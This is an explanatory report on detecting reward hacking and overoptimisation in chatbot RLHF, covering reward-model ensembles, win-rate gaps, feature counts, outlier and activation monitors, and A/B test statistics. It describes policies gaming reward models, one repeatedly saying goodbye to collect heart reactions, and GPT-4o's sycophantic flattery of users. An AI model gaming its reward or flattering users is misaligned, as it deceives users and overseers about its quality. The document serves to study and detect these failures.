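A developer can also use an ensemble to detect overfitting. If training pushes a policy towards responses that only some reward models overrate, the models' scores should increasingly diverge. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the variance among members' scores rose almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy labels during training on the ensemble's mean score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models ranked responses less consistently as reinforcement learning continued, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

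Disagreement within an ensemble is a weaker warning of overfitting when the policy is trained on that same ensemble. When Coste and colleagues subtracted the ensemble's variance from the reward, the variance rose by only about 20% with noisy labels. The policy may have avoided responses that any one member overrated, or it may have found responses that all of them overrated. The variance looks the same in both cases, so a developer who penalises disagreement during training needs other reward models to detect overfitting.

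Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can measure. Suppose J scorers have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between them. Once any differences in the scorers' starting points have been removed:

error variance left in the average = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

expected disagreement = σ² × (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J

The two add up to σ². Each scorer's error therefore divides into a part that averaging removes, which appears as disagreement, and a part that remains in the ensemble's score, which does not. With four scorers and σ² = 1:

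| Correlation between errors | Error left in the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

The ensemble whose members disagree least is the least reliable, so a developer who treated agreement as a sign of safety would wrongly judge it the safest.

A rise in disagreement is still worth investigating, because it means the policy is producing responses that the scorers rate differently. But it can be a false alarm if the individual errors cancel in the average. Afrin and Shihab also cite Gleave and Irving, who found that uncertainty estimates from an ensemble of language reward models were only weakly related to actual error.

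In one test, four judges together gave only as much information as about 1.5 independent ones. If all the judges have the same error variance, this implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, and no number of similar judges could give more information than about 1.8 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat better, because the test measured errors relative to another learned scorer, and any noise in that scorer looks like an error shared by all the judges.

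Analysing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the scorers share. If every scorer gives an extra point to responses with lists, the lists may be worth a point, or all the scorers may be wrong by a point. The scores fit both explanations equally well, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or answers that a program can check.

Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures of quality are enough to estimate the shared error, provided the measures' errors are unrelated to each other and to the scorers' errors. This condition is hard to meet for open-ended conversation. They also compared two learned scorers from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, the kind a social chatbot receives, where the two scorers tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

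*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes reducing the reward during training in proportion to the reward model's uncertainty and to uncertainty about the preferences. This could protect against responses that the reward model is unsure about, but a response that it confidently overrates would keep its full reward.

The benefit of cautious scoring rules also varies. Afrin and Shihab tested how well scorers chose the best of 32 solutions from a small model. Five scorers together picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single scorers did, and overestimated its quality less. However, none of the more complex ways of combining the scorers reliably chose better solutions than the plain mean. Eisenstein and colleagues also found only small differences between the rules.

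### Meta's reward models against human judges

Meta had people compare each version from V2 to V7 with its predecessor and with GPT-4o. Nie and colleagues report these results alongside the reward-model win rates. All figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Version | Reward-model win rate | Human win rate | Gap | Human win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
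| V2 | 53.6 | 51.3 | 2.3 | 38.5 |
| V3 | 56.5 | 50.4 | 6.1 | 37.4 |
| V4 | 57.4 | 50.2 | 7.2 | 39.6 |
| V5 | 57.6 | 52.0 | 5.6 | 44.1 |
| V6 | 56.2 | 51.3 | 4.9 | 44.5 |
| V7 | 56.5 | 52.5 | 4.0 | 46.2 |

On average, the reward models rated the new version 6.3 points above an even split, and people rated it 1.3 points above. A gap of about this size is normal even when a policy has not exploited the reward model at all, although it looks like severe exaggeration.

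Because annotators disagree, even a good reward model often differs from an individual one. Let w be the reward-model win rate, and let a be the share of comparisons in which the reward model and an annotator make the same choice. If a is the same whichever version the reward model prefers, then:

human win rate = 50% + (2a − 1) × (w − 50%)

With a = 60%, roughly the rate in Meta's experiment on annotator agreement, the lead as judged by people should be a fifth of the lead as judged by the reward model. A fifth of 6.3 is about 1.3, which is what Meta found. The match is this close partly by luck, since the 60% comes from a different set of conversations.

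At a reward-model win rate of 56%, the formula predicts a human win rate of 51.2%, a gap of 4.8 points. At 70%, it predicts 54%, a gap of 16 points. A gap that widens only because the reward-model win rate has risen is no cause for alarm. A human win rate clearly below the prediction is the sign of overoptimisation, especially if it is below 50%.

A developer can look for the cause by calculating how often people agree with the reward model when it prefers the new version and how often they agree when it prefers the old one. Suppose the reward model prefers the new version on 70% of prompts, and people agree with 50% of those choices but with 60% of its choices for the old version. The new version's human win rate is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 40% = 47%. The reward model has become less reliable when it prefers the new version, as one would expect if the policy had learned to exploit it. Meta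 published no human comparison for V12, so nobody outside the company can apply this test to it.

The individual rounds are less informative than the average. Human win rates slipped from V2 to V4 while reward-model win rates rose, which could be an early sign of overfitting, although small live tests of these three versions gave positive estimates and human win rates then recovered. Across the six versions, the two win rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.04). The reward models correctly favoured every new version, but their win rates did not indicate which versions had improved most.

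The comparison with GPT-4o is useful because the opponent stays the same. On a Bradley-Terry scale, the rise in win rate from 38.5% to 46.2% implies that people would prefer V7 to V2 about 58% of the time. Combining the five human win rates from V3 to V7 gives a similar 56%. Combining the reward-model win rates gives 80%, although retraining between rounds makes that number unreliable. Small overestimates in each round can add up to a large overestimate of long-term progress, and comparing against a fixed opponent reveals this with little extra work.

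### How many human comparisons are enough

Differences as small as Meta's require large samples. If people choose the new version in 52% of 2,400 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval barely excludes 50%. A developer who collects 2,400 comparisons would therefore miss a true win rate of 52% about half the time, because the observed rate is as likely to fall below 52% as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 4,900 comparisons. Detecting a true win rate of 51.3%, Meta's average, equally often takes about 11,600.

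Detecting a change in the human win rate between rounds takes even more comparisons. To establish that the rate has dropped from 52% in one round to 50% in the next, a developer needs about 9,800 comparisons in each. About 780 comparisons are enough to detect a large reversal, where people prefer the new version only 45% of the time.

These figures assume that every comparison is independent and has a winner. Ties add little information, and choices within one conversation tend to resemble each other. If each conversation provides ten choices with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the developer needs 1.9 times as many choices, or about 9,300 to detect a 52% win rate. Nie and colleagues give no sample sizes or intervals for their human comparisons, so some of the variation between V2 and V7 may be chance.

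Raters also agree least when the chatbots they compare are close in quality. In the Llama 2 evaluations, a measure of rater agreement (1 is perfect) ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and was toward the lower end for nearly equal pairs.

The Llama 2 team found a way to reduce the cost of human testing. When it collected comparisons to train the next reward model, it drew responses from both the new and previous versions of the chat model, so the same judgements also served as a human test of the new version. Because the responses were new, the team could also check the current reward model against the judgements before training on them. A company that collects tens of thousands of comparisons per round could get a reasonably precise human win rate this way, but only after training the new version.

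### Accuracy on a benchmark

Testing a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of human comparisons before training is simpler, but the result does not reliably show how well the model will hold up. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between this accuracy and the performance of policies trained against the model, and warns that accuracy can fail to reveal overoptimisation. The 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained, for example, had nearly equal accuracy but chose different responses.

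A benchmark tests a reward model on existing responses, but training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models strongly preferred some well-written but subtly false answers to honest, less helpful ones. Such pairs may be too rare in a benchmark to affect its average, but a policy can learn to write such false answers all the time.

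A judge's overall correlation with the labels can also overstate its ability to pick the best response to a given prompt. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 audit by Landesberg, covering 5,000 prompts with four responses each, in which it did so by a wide margin. Suppose that differences between prompts account for 80% of the variation in quality. A judge that recognises which prompts tend to get good responses, but scores the responses to each prompt at random, can reach a correlation of 0.8. It would be useless for training, which depends on comparing responses to the same prompt.

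Benchmarks of paired responses to the same prompt avoid this fault, and a reward model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good target. But a developer has to optimise against a reward model to find out how it behaves under optimisation. A small trial is to use it to pick the best of 4, 16 and 64 responses, and have people or an unrelated scorer judge the picks. If the picks stop improving or get worse as the number rises, the reward model is already overrating some of what the policy can write. The trial doesn't show how the reward model will score responses that the policy learns to write only later in training.

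## Signs in the responses and inside the models

A developer can check a new version's responses for signs of overoptimisation before any person or second model has judged them. For example, a script can count in minutes how many responses contain lists. If the share rose from 10% in the old version to 40% in the new one, something in training favoured lists. Researchers have also looked for warning signs in the numbers a model computes while it reads or writes a response.

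### Counting surface features

Reward models tend to overvalue features that are easy to detect but only loosely related to quality, such as length, lists, emojis, stock phrases and flattery. For example, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 responses against their lengths and found that longer responses tended to score higher.

Meta's team keeps a list of such features and revises it over time. Some are yes-or-no properties, such as whether a response contains "I feel like", and others are numbers, such as an emoji count. Nie and colleagues describe checking each feature in three places. In the preference data, they compare how common it is in chosen and rejected responses, since a reward model can learn to reward whatever is more common in the chosen ones. In rejection sampling, they compare accepted responses with discarded ones, which shows whether the feature already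 affects selection. They also measure it in the policy's own responses after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, to find the stage that changed it.

Checking the preference data alone can miss a bias. In the comparisons that Eisenstein and colleagues used, preferred responses contained lists no more often than rejected ones, yet training made lists far more common. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that the preference labels in three datasets favoured longer responses only slightly, but the resulting reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. When they balanced the data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared for two datasets but only fell from 0.67 to 0.62 for the third.

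Counting features in the trained policy's responses is therefore the more dependable check, although it is possible only after training. It also reveals habits that are hard to notice in a single conversation. One "OMG" looks natural, but Meta's model used it in about 4% of responses, and "LOL" and "mind blown" in about 3% each. The team wrote a program to remove such phrases from the fine-tuning data and the reinforcement learning prompts, and this cut their frequency in live traffic by 60%.

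### What the counts showed for V12

Nie and colleagues publish several of these counts for the releases after launch. Length is the average number of tokens, and the other columns are percentages of responses. A "wall of text" is a long response without proper formatting.

| Version | Length | With a list | With an emoji | Wall of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 67.8 | 1.2 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| V9 | 55.2 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
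| V10 | 45.2 | 6.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| V11 | 50.8 | 7.6 | 15.9 | 2.4 |
| V12 | 50.2 | 9.9 | 16.7 | 1.3 |
| V13 | 42.7 | – | – | 6.8 |
| V14 | 40.6 | 13.2 | – | 0.9 |
| V15 | 44.8 | 13.2 | – | – |

V12 does not stand out in any of these columns. Its responses were slightly shorter than V11's and had fewer walls of text. Lists became a little more common, but they were even more common in V14, which had the largest gain in breadth.

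The emoji figures also don't match the paper's account of the failure. The text describes a sharp rise in emoji use at V11 and V12, which Meta then corrected. But in the table, emoji use fell at V11 and rose by less than one percentage point at V12, and the entries for the versions after the correction are blank. The paper's chart gives a relative change of 238.5% from V1 to V15. If that were a rise from the table's 27.8% for V1, 94% of V15's responses would contain emojis, so the chart and the table probably measure different things.

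V12 may have put more emojis into each response without using them in more responses. It may also have used more of them with real users, since Meta counted emojis and lists on internal prompts, whereas V12's high win rate came from user traffic. Developers can check for both by recording the number of emojis per response as well as the share of responses that contain any, using the same prompts as for the win rate.

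### Emojis that the reward model could not see

A feature can become more common even when the reward model has no access to it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

The team thinks this happens because language models imitate the style of earlier turns in a conversation. If those turns contain emojis, the policy adds more, and correcting the reward model doesn't stop it. Meta therefore started cleaning the training prompts as well.

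Imitation explains why the policy used emojis at all, but it is less clear why training would more than double them, since the policy could already copy earlier turns at the first step. The reward model may have given higher scores to cheerful wording, which the policy tends to write with emojis. Reinforcement learning makes the whole of a high-scoring response more likely, including the parts hidden from the reward model. Repeating the experiment with emojis also removed from the prompts would help separate the two explanations, but the team reports no such run.

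Under either explanation, a rising count doesn't prove that the feature raises the reward model's score. A more direct test is to score the same response with and without its emojis. If the score barely changes, retraining the reward model to penalise emojis is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Win rates on matched pairs

To find out how much a feature contributes to a high win rate, a developer can recalculate the win rate using only pairs in which the old and new responses are alike in that feature. In this invented example, the reward model prefers the new version on 650 of 1,000 prompts:

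| New response compared with old | Pairs | New version wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% longer | 600 | 450 | 75% |
| Within 10% | 300 | 156 | 52% |
| More than 10% shorter | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| All | 1,000 | 650 | 65% |

The overall win rate is 15 points above an even split, but among responses of similar length the lead is only 2 points. Most of the apparent improvement is therefore associated with response length.

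The test is less precise than the overall win rate because it discards most of the pairs. With 300 matched pairs, the 95% interval around 52% runs from about 46% to 58%, so as much as half of the original lead might remain. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 2,400 matched pairs, or 8,000 prompts if 30% produce a match.

The matched prompts may also be unrepresentative. Two versions often write equally long responses to a prompt because little has changed in how they respond to it. The win rate on such prompts would be near 50% even if the new version were much better on others. Generating several responses per prompt from each version and matching them by length within each prompt reduces this problem. Another option is to fit a regression to all the pairs and estimate the win rate at a length difference of zero.

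If the new version's responses are longer because they explain more fully, matching on length will hide some of the real gain. A lead that remains after matching may still come from another feature that the reward model overrates. A developer can also match on emojis, lists or tone, but each extra condition leaves fewer pairs.

### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues applied the same idea to average scores. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on three tasks, grouped responses from before and after training into 20-token length bands, and measured how much the score rose within each band. They also trained policies without a learned reward model, rewarding them only for approaching a target length. The win rates below compare each policy with the starting policy, as judged by language models.

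| Task | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Score gain left within length bands | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the rise in score came from longer answers. The estimate that 2% came from other changes is uncertain because few responses from before and after training fell into the same length bands. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average length at 120 tokens, 15% of the score gain remained. On Stack, the starting policy's answers were already close to the length limit, so lengthening them could raise the score less.

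*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reviews these findings and concludes that length explains most of the apparent gain from RLHF in chat. The WebGPT and RLCD results fit this conclusion, but on Stack slightly more than half of the score gain remained after correcting for length.

Length alone doesn't explain the length reward's success with the judges. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens per answer and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight responses from the starting policy averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Training had changed more than the length, possibly because the KL penalty discouraged empty repetition and left more descriptive writing as the easiest way to reach the target.

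Models used as judges can share the bias. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites evidence that GPT-4 favours wordy answers as a judge. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that uses a model as judge. When its scores were corrected for length, its agreement with a public ranking based on human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

A developer can check for length bias before using the reward model in training by measuring its accuracy separately on pairs where annotators preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. A model that always chose the longer response would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. In one comparison from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a reward model that already included a length penalty scored 80% and 59%, a difference not visible in its overall accuracy of 70%.

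### The distribution of scores

An average score can rise by one point because every response scores one point higher, or because one response in ten scores ten points higher. The second pattern is worth checking, since the policy may have learned a trick that works on some prompts. An easy way to check is to read the responses with the largest gains.

The two responses being compared must answer the same prompt, because changing the mix of prompts can alter the overall distribution even if the policy stays the same. Nie and colleagues don't publish score distributions for V12 or propose a threshold for calling one unusual. Wolf and colleagues found that proxy and gold distributions diverge, but developers can't use this divergence as a threshold because they have no gold scores.

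### Outliers in a compressed representation

Counting features works only for habits that someone has thought to count. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, propose a more general alarm based on a special kind of reward model. InfoRM converts each prompt and response into a short list of numbers, 128 in the best-performing version, and calculates the score from those numbers alone. Its training objective is:

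I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the text, S is the list of numbers, Y is the human preference, and I measures how much information one variable carries about another. The first term rewards InfoRM for keeping information that predicts the preference, while the second penalises it for keeping anything else, with β setting the size of the penalty.

Each response is then a point in a 128-dimensional space. The team asked GPT-4 to mark responses as overoptimised if they were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Most of the marked responses lay far from the starting policy's responses.

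The *cluster separation index* measures this pattern. A program groups the new policy's responses into clusters and measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response of the starting policy. It then multiplies each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and adds up the results. If 80 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.5 and 20 form another at a distance of 10, the index is 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 10 = 240, and most of it comes from the small, distant cluster. The index grows with the number of responses, so comparisons need samples of equal size.

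When the team trained a policy against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. InfoRM served only as a monitor in this test, so a developer could use it while training against a different reward model. The proposed rule stops training when the latest change in the index is more than 10 times the average of all earlier changes. If the index had been changing by about 2 at each check, a change of 25 would stop the run. The rule detects only sudden failures. An index that rises by 2 at every check will never trigger it, however high the index gets.

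Miao and colleagues checked the index on sixteen datasets and found that it jumped when outliers appeared. This agreement is close to automatic, because the index is calculated from the distances of those outliers. GPT-4's labels provide more independent evidence, but the team doesn't report how often the alarm missed a real decline or went off when there was none. The team also acknowledges that the alarm has some delay.

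### A fixed test for outliers

A later version of the method replaces clusters with a statistical test for each response. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a shift in directions where the starting policy's responses vary less.

If the starting policy's points follow a multidimensional bell curve, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. With 128 dimensions, its average is 128 and only 1% of the starting policy's responses exceed about 168. The team flags responses above this limit and reports the share flagged. That share should be about 1% for an unchanged policy, but the team first removes unusual responses from the reference set, which could raise it.

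The share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply for policies trained against ordinary reward models. The team found this pattern with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On two datasets, with GPT-4 as judge, using this signal to stop training early gave better policies than a KL penalty did. But the 1% limit applies to single responses, and the team gives no general figure for the share at which a developer should stop.

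The team also trained policies with a penalty on the same distance. The share of outliers from these policies stayed low, but this is weak evidence that the policies were better, because the training directly discouraged outliers. Like disagreement in an ensemble, the signal loses much of its value as a warning once it is part of the training target.

In both versions, an outlier is a response that differs from the starting policy's, but it isn't necessarily worse. For example, Meta's V14 replied in the user's own language much more often than V13, so its responses may well have moved far from V13's in such a space. Choosing a reference is also harder over many rounds. Measuring each model against its predecessor could miss a slow decline, while measuring against the original could flag a year of real improvements.

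Neither method works with an ordinary reward model's internal representation, where outliers were often normal responses. A developer would have to train an InfoRM model to use either one. Both studies included training on real human preferences, but neither tested the methods on a released product or over repeated rounds of retraining.

### Energy loss and other internal signals

Energy loss is computed from the policy itself, so it needs no special reward model. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a list's energy as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. If the final layer receives (3, −2, 1) and produces (1, −1, 2), the energy falls from 6 to 4, a loss of 2. A response's energy loss is the average loss over its tokens.

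Energy loss rose steadily during PPO in all the models tested, and it rose more in responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking. A steady rise is therefore normal and only an excessive one is a warning, but the definition includes no threshold for "excessive", so a developer would have to find a suitable one for each model.

The theoretical link between energy loss and quality is also weak. The team proves that, under certain conditions, higher energy loss lowers the maximum amount of information that a response can share with its prompt. A lower maximum doesn't necessarily reduce the amount actually shared, so the response can stay relevant.

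There is better evidence for using energy loss as a training penalty. With Llama 3 8B on the AlpacaFarm instructions, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with an energy-loss penalty 51% of the time and the one trained with a KL penalty 20% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. This shows that limiting energy loss can help training, but not that monitoring it would identify a bad release.

A newer approach trains a detector on known examples. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) starts with two versions of a language model, one fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and one that serves as a control. It records both versions' internal activations at every token, converts them into a smaller set of features with sparse autoencoders, and trains a classifier on those features. As a model writes a response, the classifier estimates the probability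 that the response involves reward hacking.

This could give an earlier warning than a test on finished responses. But the hacking model learned from deliberate examples, whereas a policy in production drifts towards whatever its current reward model overrates. A detector trained on one kind of exploitation may not recognise another. Meta could have trained a detector on V12's responses, but only after the live test had revealed a problem with them.

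## What live tests can show, and how they mislead

Checks on scores and responses only predict how people will react to a new version. An A/B test measures the reaction directly, which is why Meta trusted its live result over V12's high win rate. But a live test can be too small or too short to detect a real change. It can also accurately measure something a developer shouldn't be trying to increase. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in its A/B test, and began withdrawing it three days later.

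### How many users it takes to detect a 1% fall

The width of a confidence interval depends on how many users are in the test and how much they differ from one another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 95% level, each group needs about:

users per group = 15.7 × (s / δ)²

Here δ is the change as a fraction of the average, and s is the standard deviation among users divided by their average. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the extra 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of reaching that threshold.

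Suppose users are active on two days a week on average, with a standard deviation of two days, so that s = 1 for breadth. Message counts vary much more, because a few people write a great deal, so suppose that s = 3 for depth. If users behave independently and the groups are the same size, each group needs:

| Change to detect | Breadth (all users) | Depth (active users) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,300 | 57,000 |
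| 2% | 39,000 | 353,000 |
| 1% | 157,000 | 1.4 million |

Nie and colleagues don't publish the number of users in Meta's tests, but their intervals show how precise the tests were. By the same 80% standard, only three of the eight breadth tests (V12, V13 and V15) and none of the eight depth tests could detect a 1% fall. V12's depth test would have needed about 15 times as many users. Even splitting all of Meta's traffic between the two versions, instead of giving each the usual 10%, would provide only five times as many.

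An imprecise test also exaggerates the changes it does detect. If V12's true effect on depth was −1%, the test had only about an 11% chance of giving a significant result, and any significant estimate would have been at least 2.7% in either direction. The published figure of −2.9% is barely past that threshold, so the real loss may have been smaller.

### Why a ratio needs its own kind of interval

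A lift is a ratio of two averages, and both have sampling error. Suppose that in a small trial, active users send an average of 44 messages each with the new version and 40 with the old one, a lift of 10%, and each average has a standard error of 4. Treating the old version's average as exact would give an interval from −9.6% to 29.6%, which is too narrow.

Fieller's method tests every possible value r of the true ratio. If r is correct, the new average minus r times the old average should be zero apart from sampling error. That difference follows a bell curve when the two averages do, even though their ratio doesn't. The interval contains every r for which:

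(new − r × old)² ≤ 1.96² × (SE_new² + r² × SE_old²)

In the example, the range is −15.6% to 44.4%. It extends further above 10% than below because the old average is the denominator, and a slightly lower denominator raises the ratio more than a slightly higher one reduces it.

This asymmetry almost disappears in a large test because the old average is known very precisely, as is the case for most of Meta's results after launch. It matters more in small trials, such as the ones Meta ran before launch.

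In large tests, a more serious mistake is to treat messages as independent when users were randomised. Meta assigned users, not messages, to each version, and one person's messages tend to resemble each other, so Nie and colleagues calculate one total per user before estimating the error. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Meta's general AI assistant, also assigned users at random but treated each of a million prompts per group as independent. It reported that one version received 9.7% more heart reactions (p = 0.034). If each user wrote ten prompts and reactions from the same user had a correlation of just 0.05, the p-value would be about 0.08. The study's larger result, a 28% increase, would still be clearly significant after the same correction.

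### Many versions and many metrics

Meta's eight releases after launch produced 16 headline results, two per release. If no version had any effect and the results were independent, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of results, so each would need a p-value below 0.3% instead of 5%. Nine of Meta's 11 significant results meet this threshold, but V10's gain and V12's loss in depth do not.

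A strict correction reduces false alarms but makes real losses easier to miss, so it suits claims of improvement better than warnings of harm. V12's depth result is still a good reason to investigate.

Choosing the best of several candidates creates another bias. Suppose five candidates are exactly as good as the current version, and a separate test of each has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. On average, the best-looking candidate will show a lift of about 0.6 percentage points, entirely by chance. Selecting a response for its high reward-model score inflates that score in the same way. A second test of the winner on new users gives an unbiased estimate, because its result played no part in the choice.

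Companies run more live tests than they publish, and each one is another chance to get a good result by luck. For example, Nie and colleagues also ran A/B tests of promising changes to their training recipe, but report only a few of them.

### What a week leaves out

People may use a new version more simply because it is new. Suppose a version raises activity by 4% in its first week. One percentage point of this is permanent, and the other three come from curiosity that halves every week. A seven-day test would show the full 4%, but the average lift over twelve weeks is only 1.5%. A short test can also underestimate a new version, because people who are used to the old one may dislike any change at first and then adapt to it.

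A developer can look for both patterns by plotting the lift against the number of days since each user first got the new version. A falling line suggests novelty, although daily estimates are much noisier than the weekly one. A better check is to leave a small group of users on an old version for several months. Compounding Meta's eight breadth lifts gives a total gain of about 21%, but this assumes that every first-week gain lasted. Nie and colleagues report no long-term comparison that would test this assumption. They chart a rise in total engagement, but acknowledge that model updates don't explain all of it.

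A week is also too short to observe people gradually losing interest in the chatbot or coming to depend on it. But by the time a three-month test of one version had finished, Meta would have replaced that version at least once.

### When an early measure stands in for a later outcome

A *surrogate* is an early measure used in place of an outcome that takes longer to observe, as when doctors measure blood pressure instead of waiting to see who has a heart attack. First-week engagement is a surrogate for whether people find a chatbot worthwhile over months, and the reward model's score is in turn a surrogate for first-week engagement.

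Han and colleagues examined a surrogate both before and after training a policy to increase it. The surrogate was the heart (or "love") reaction, which users of Meta's assistant give to about 0.1% of messages. The team chose it partly because it correlated with retention. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on a new user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

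This association doesn't show that sending hearts causes users to return, because someone who already likes the assistant is more likely to do both. Even if the link were causal, the effect would be tiny at realistic rates. If the share means hearts per message, raising it from 0.1% to 0.128% would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

The team then trained a user-signal model to predict hearts. Across ten past versions of the assistant, the model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in heart reactions. With ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so this was strong evidence that the model could rank releases. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly for hearts.

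Next, the team trained three policies with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often send a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. Both policies trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The policy with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear.

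The user-signal model correctly predicted that hearts would rise, but hearts had become a poor measure of satisfaction. Suppose the heart rate depends on a response's quality plus its number of farewells, and that quality varied four times as much as farewells among past versions. The correlation between hearts and quality would then be 0.97. If training now adds farewells and leaves quality alone, hearts rise and quality doesn't. The correlation is accurate for past versions, which differed mainly in quality, but it doesn't predict the effect of a change that only adds farewells.

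A surrogate metric is reliable for judging a change only if it captures the change's whole effect on the later outcome. Heart reactions don't meet this condition when the model says farewell, because farewells receive hearts without improving the conversation and may end it early. Han and colleagues report heart reactions for their live test but not retention, so it is unclear whether the change that increased hearts also led fewer users to return.

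### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update failed in the opposite way to V12. The new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, did well in both its offline evaluations and its live test, but it was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users whether or not they were right.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account that described the training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which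 had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Testing new rewards separately can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for flattery and two new rewards each add 0.6. With either new reward alone, flattery still lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. With both, flattery raises it by 0.2, so training starts to encourage flattery.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required before release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of responses, and patterns of use, and the results suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to trust the positive results or the testers'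 concerns, and it released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Thumbs-up feedback was both a reward in training and a measure of success in the live test, so the test was not independent of the training target, even though it used real people. Higher user approval mainly showed that training had raised approval, just as a high win rate mainly shows that a policy has learned to score well on its own reward model.

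### What later reporting added

Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate updates and chosen a handful for the A/B test. The winner, known internally as HH, did better on thumbs-ups, and four employees said that people who got it were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

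Daily return is similar to Meta's breadth metric, so HH would probably have passed a live test like Meta's too. Replacing thumbs-ups with engagement would not have prevented this failure.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate users. After the release, the most vocal users complained of absurd flattery. The A/B test may still have been right about what the average user preferred, because people who complain in public are not a random sample, and flattery that seems pleasant in one's own chat may look worse beside screenshots of other people's chats.

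The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. The company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test against GG could only show whether HH was better or worse than a model that was already too sycophantic.

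OpenAI had begun using feedback earlier, through a method known internally as "local user preference optimization", according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The method trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, and ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day. People who worked on the model said that versions trained heavily in this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Some staff had warned that overusing the method could make the model unsafe.

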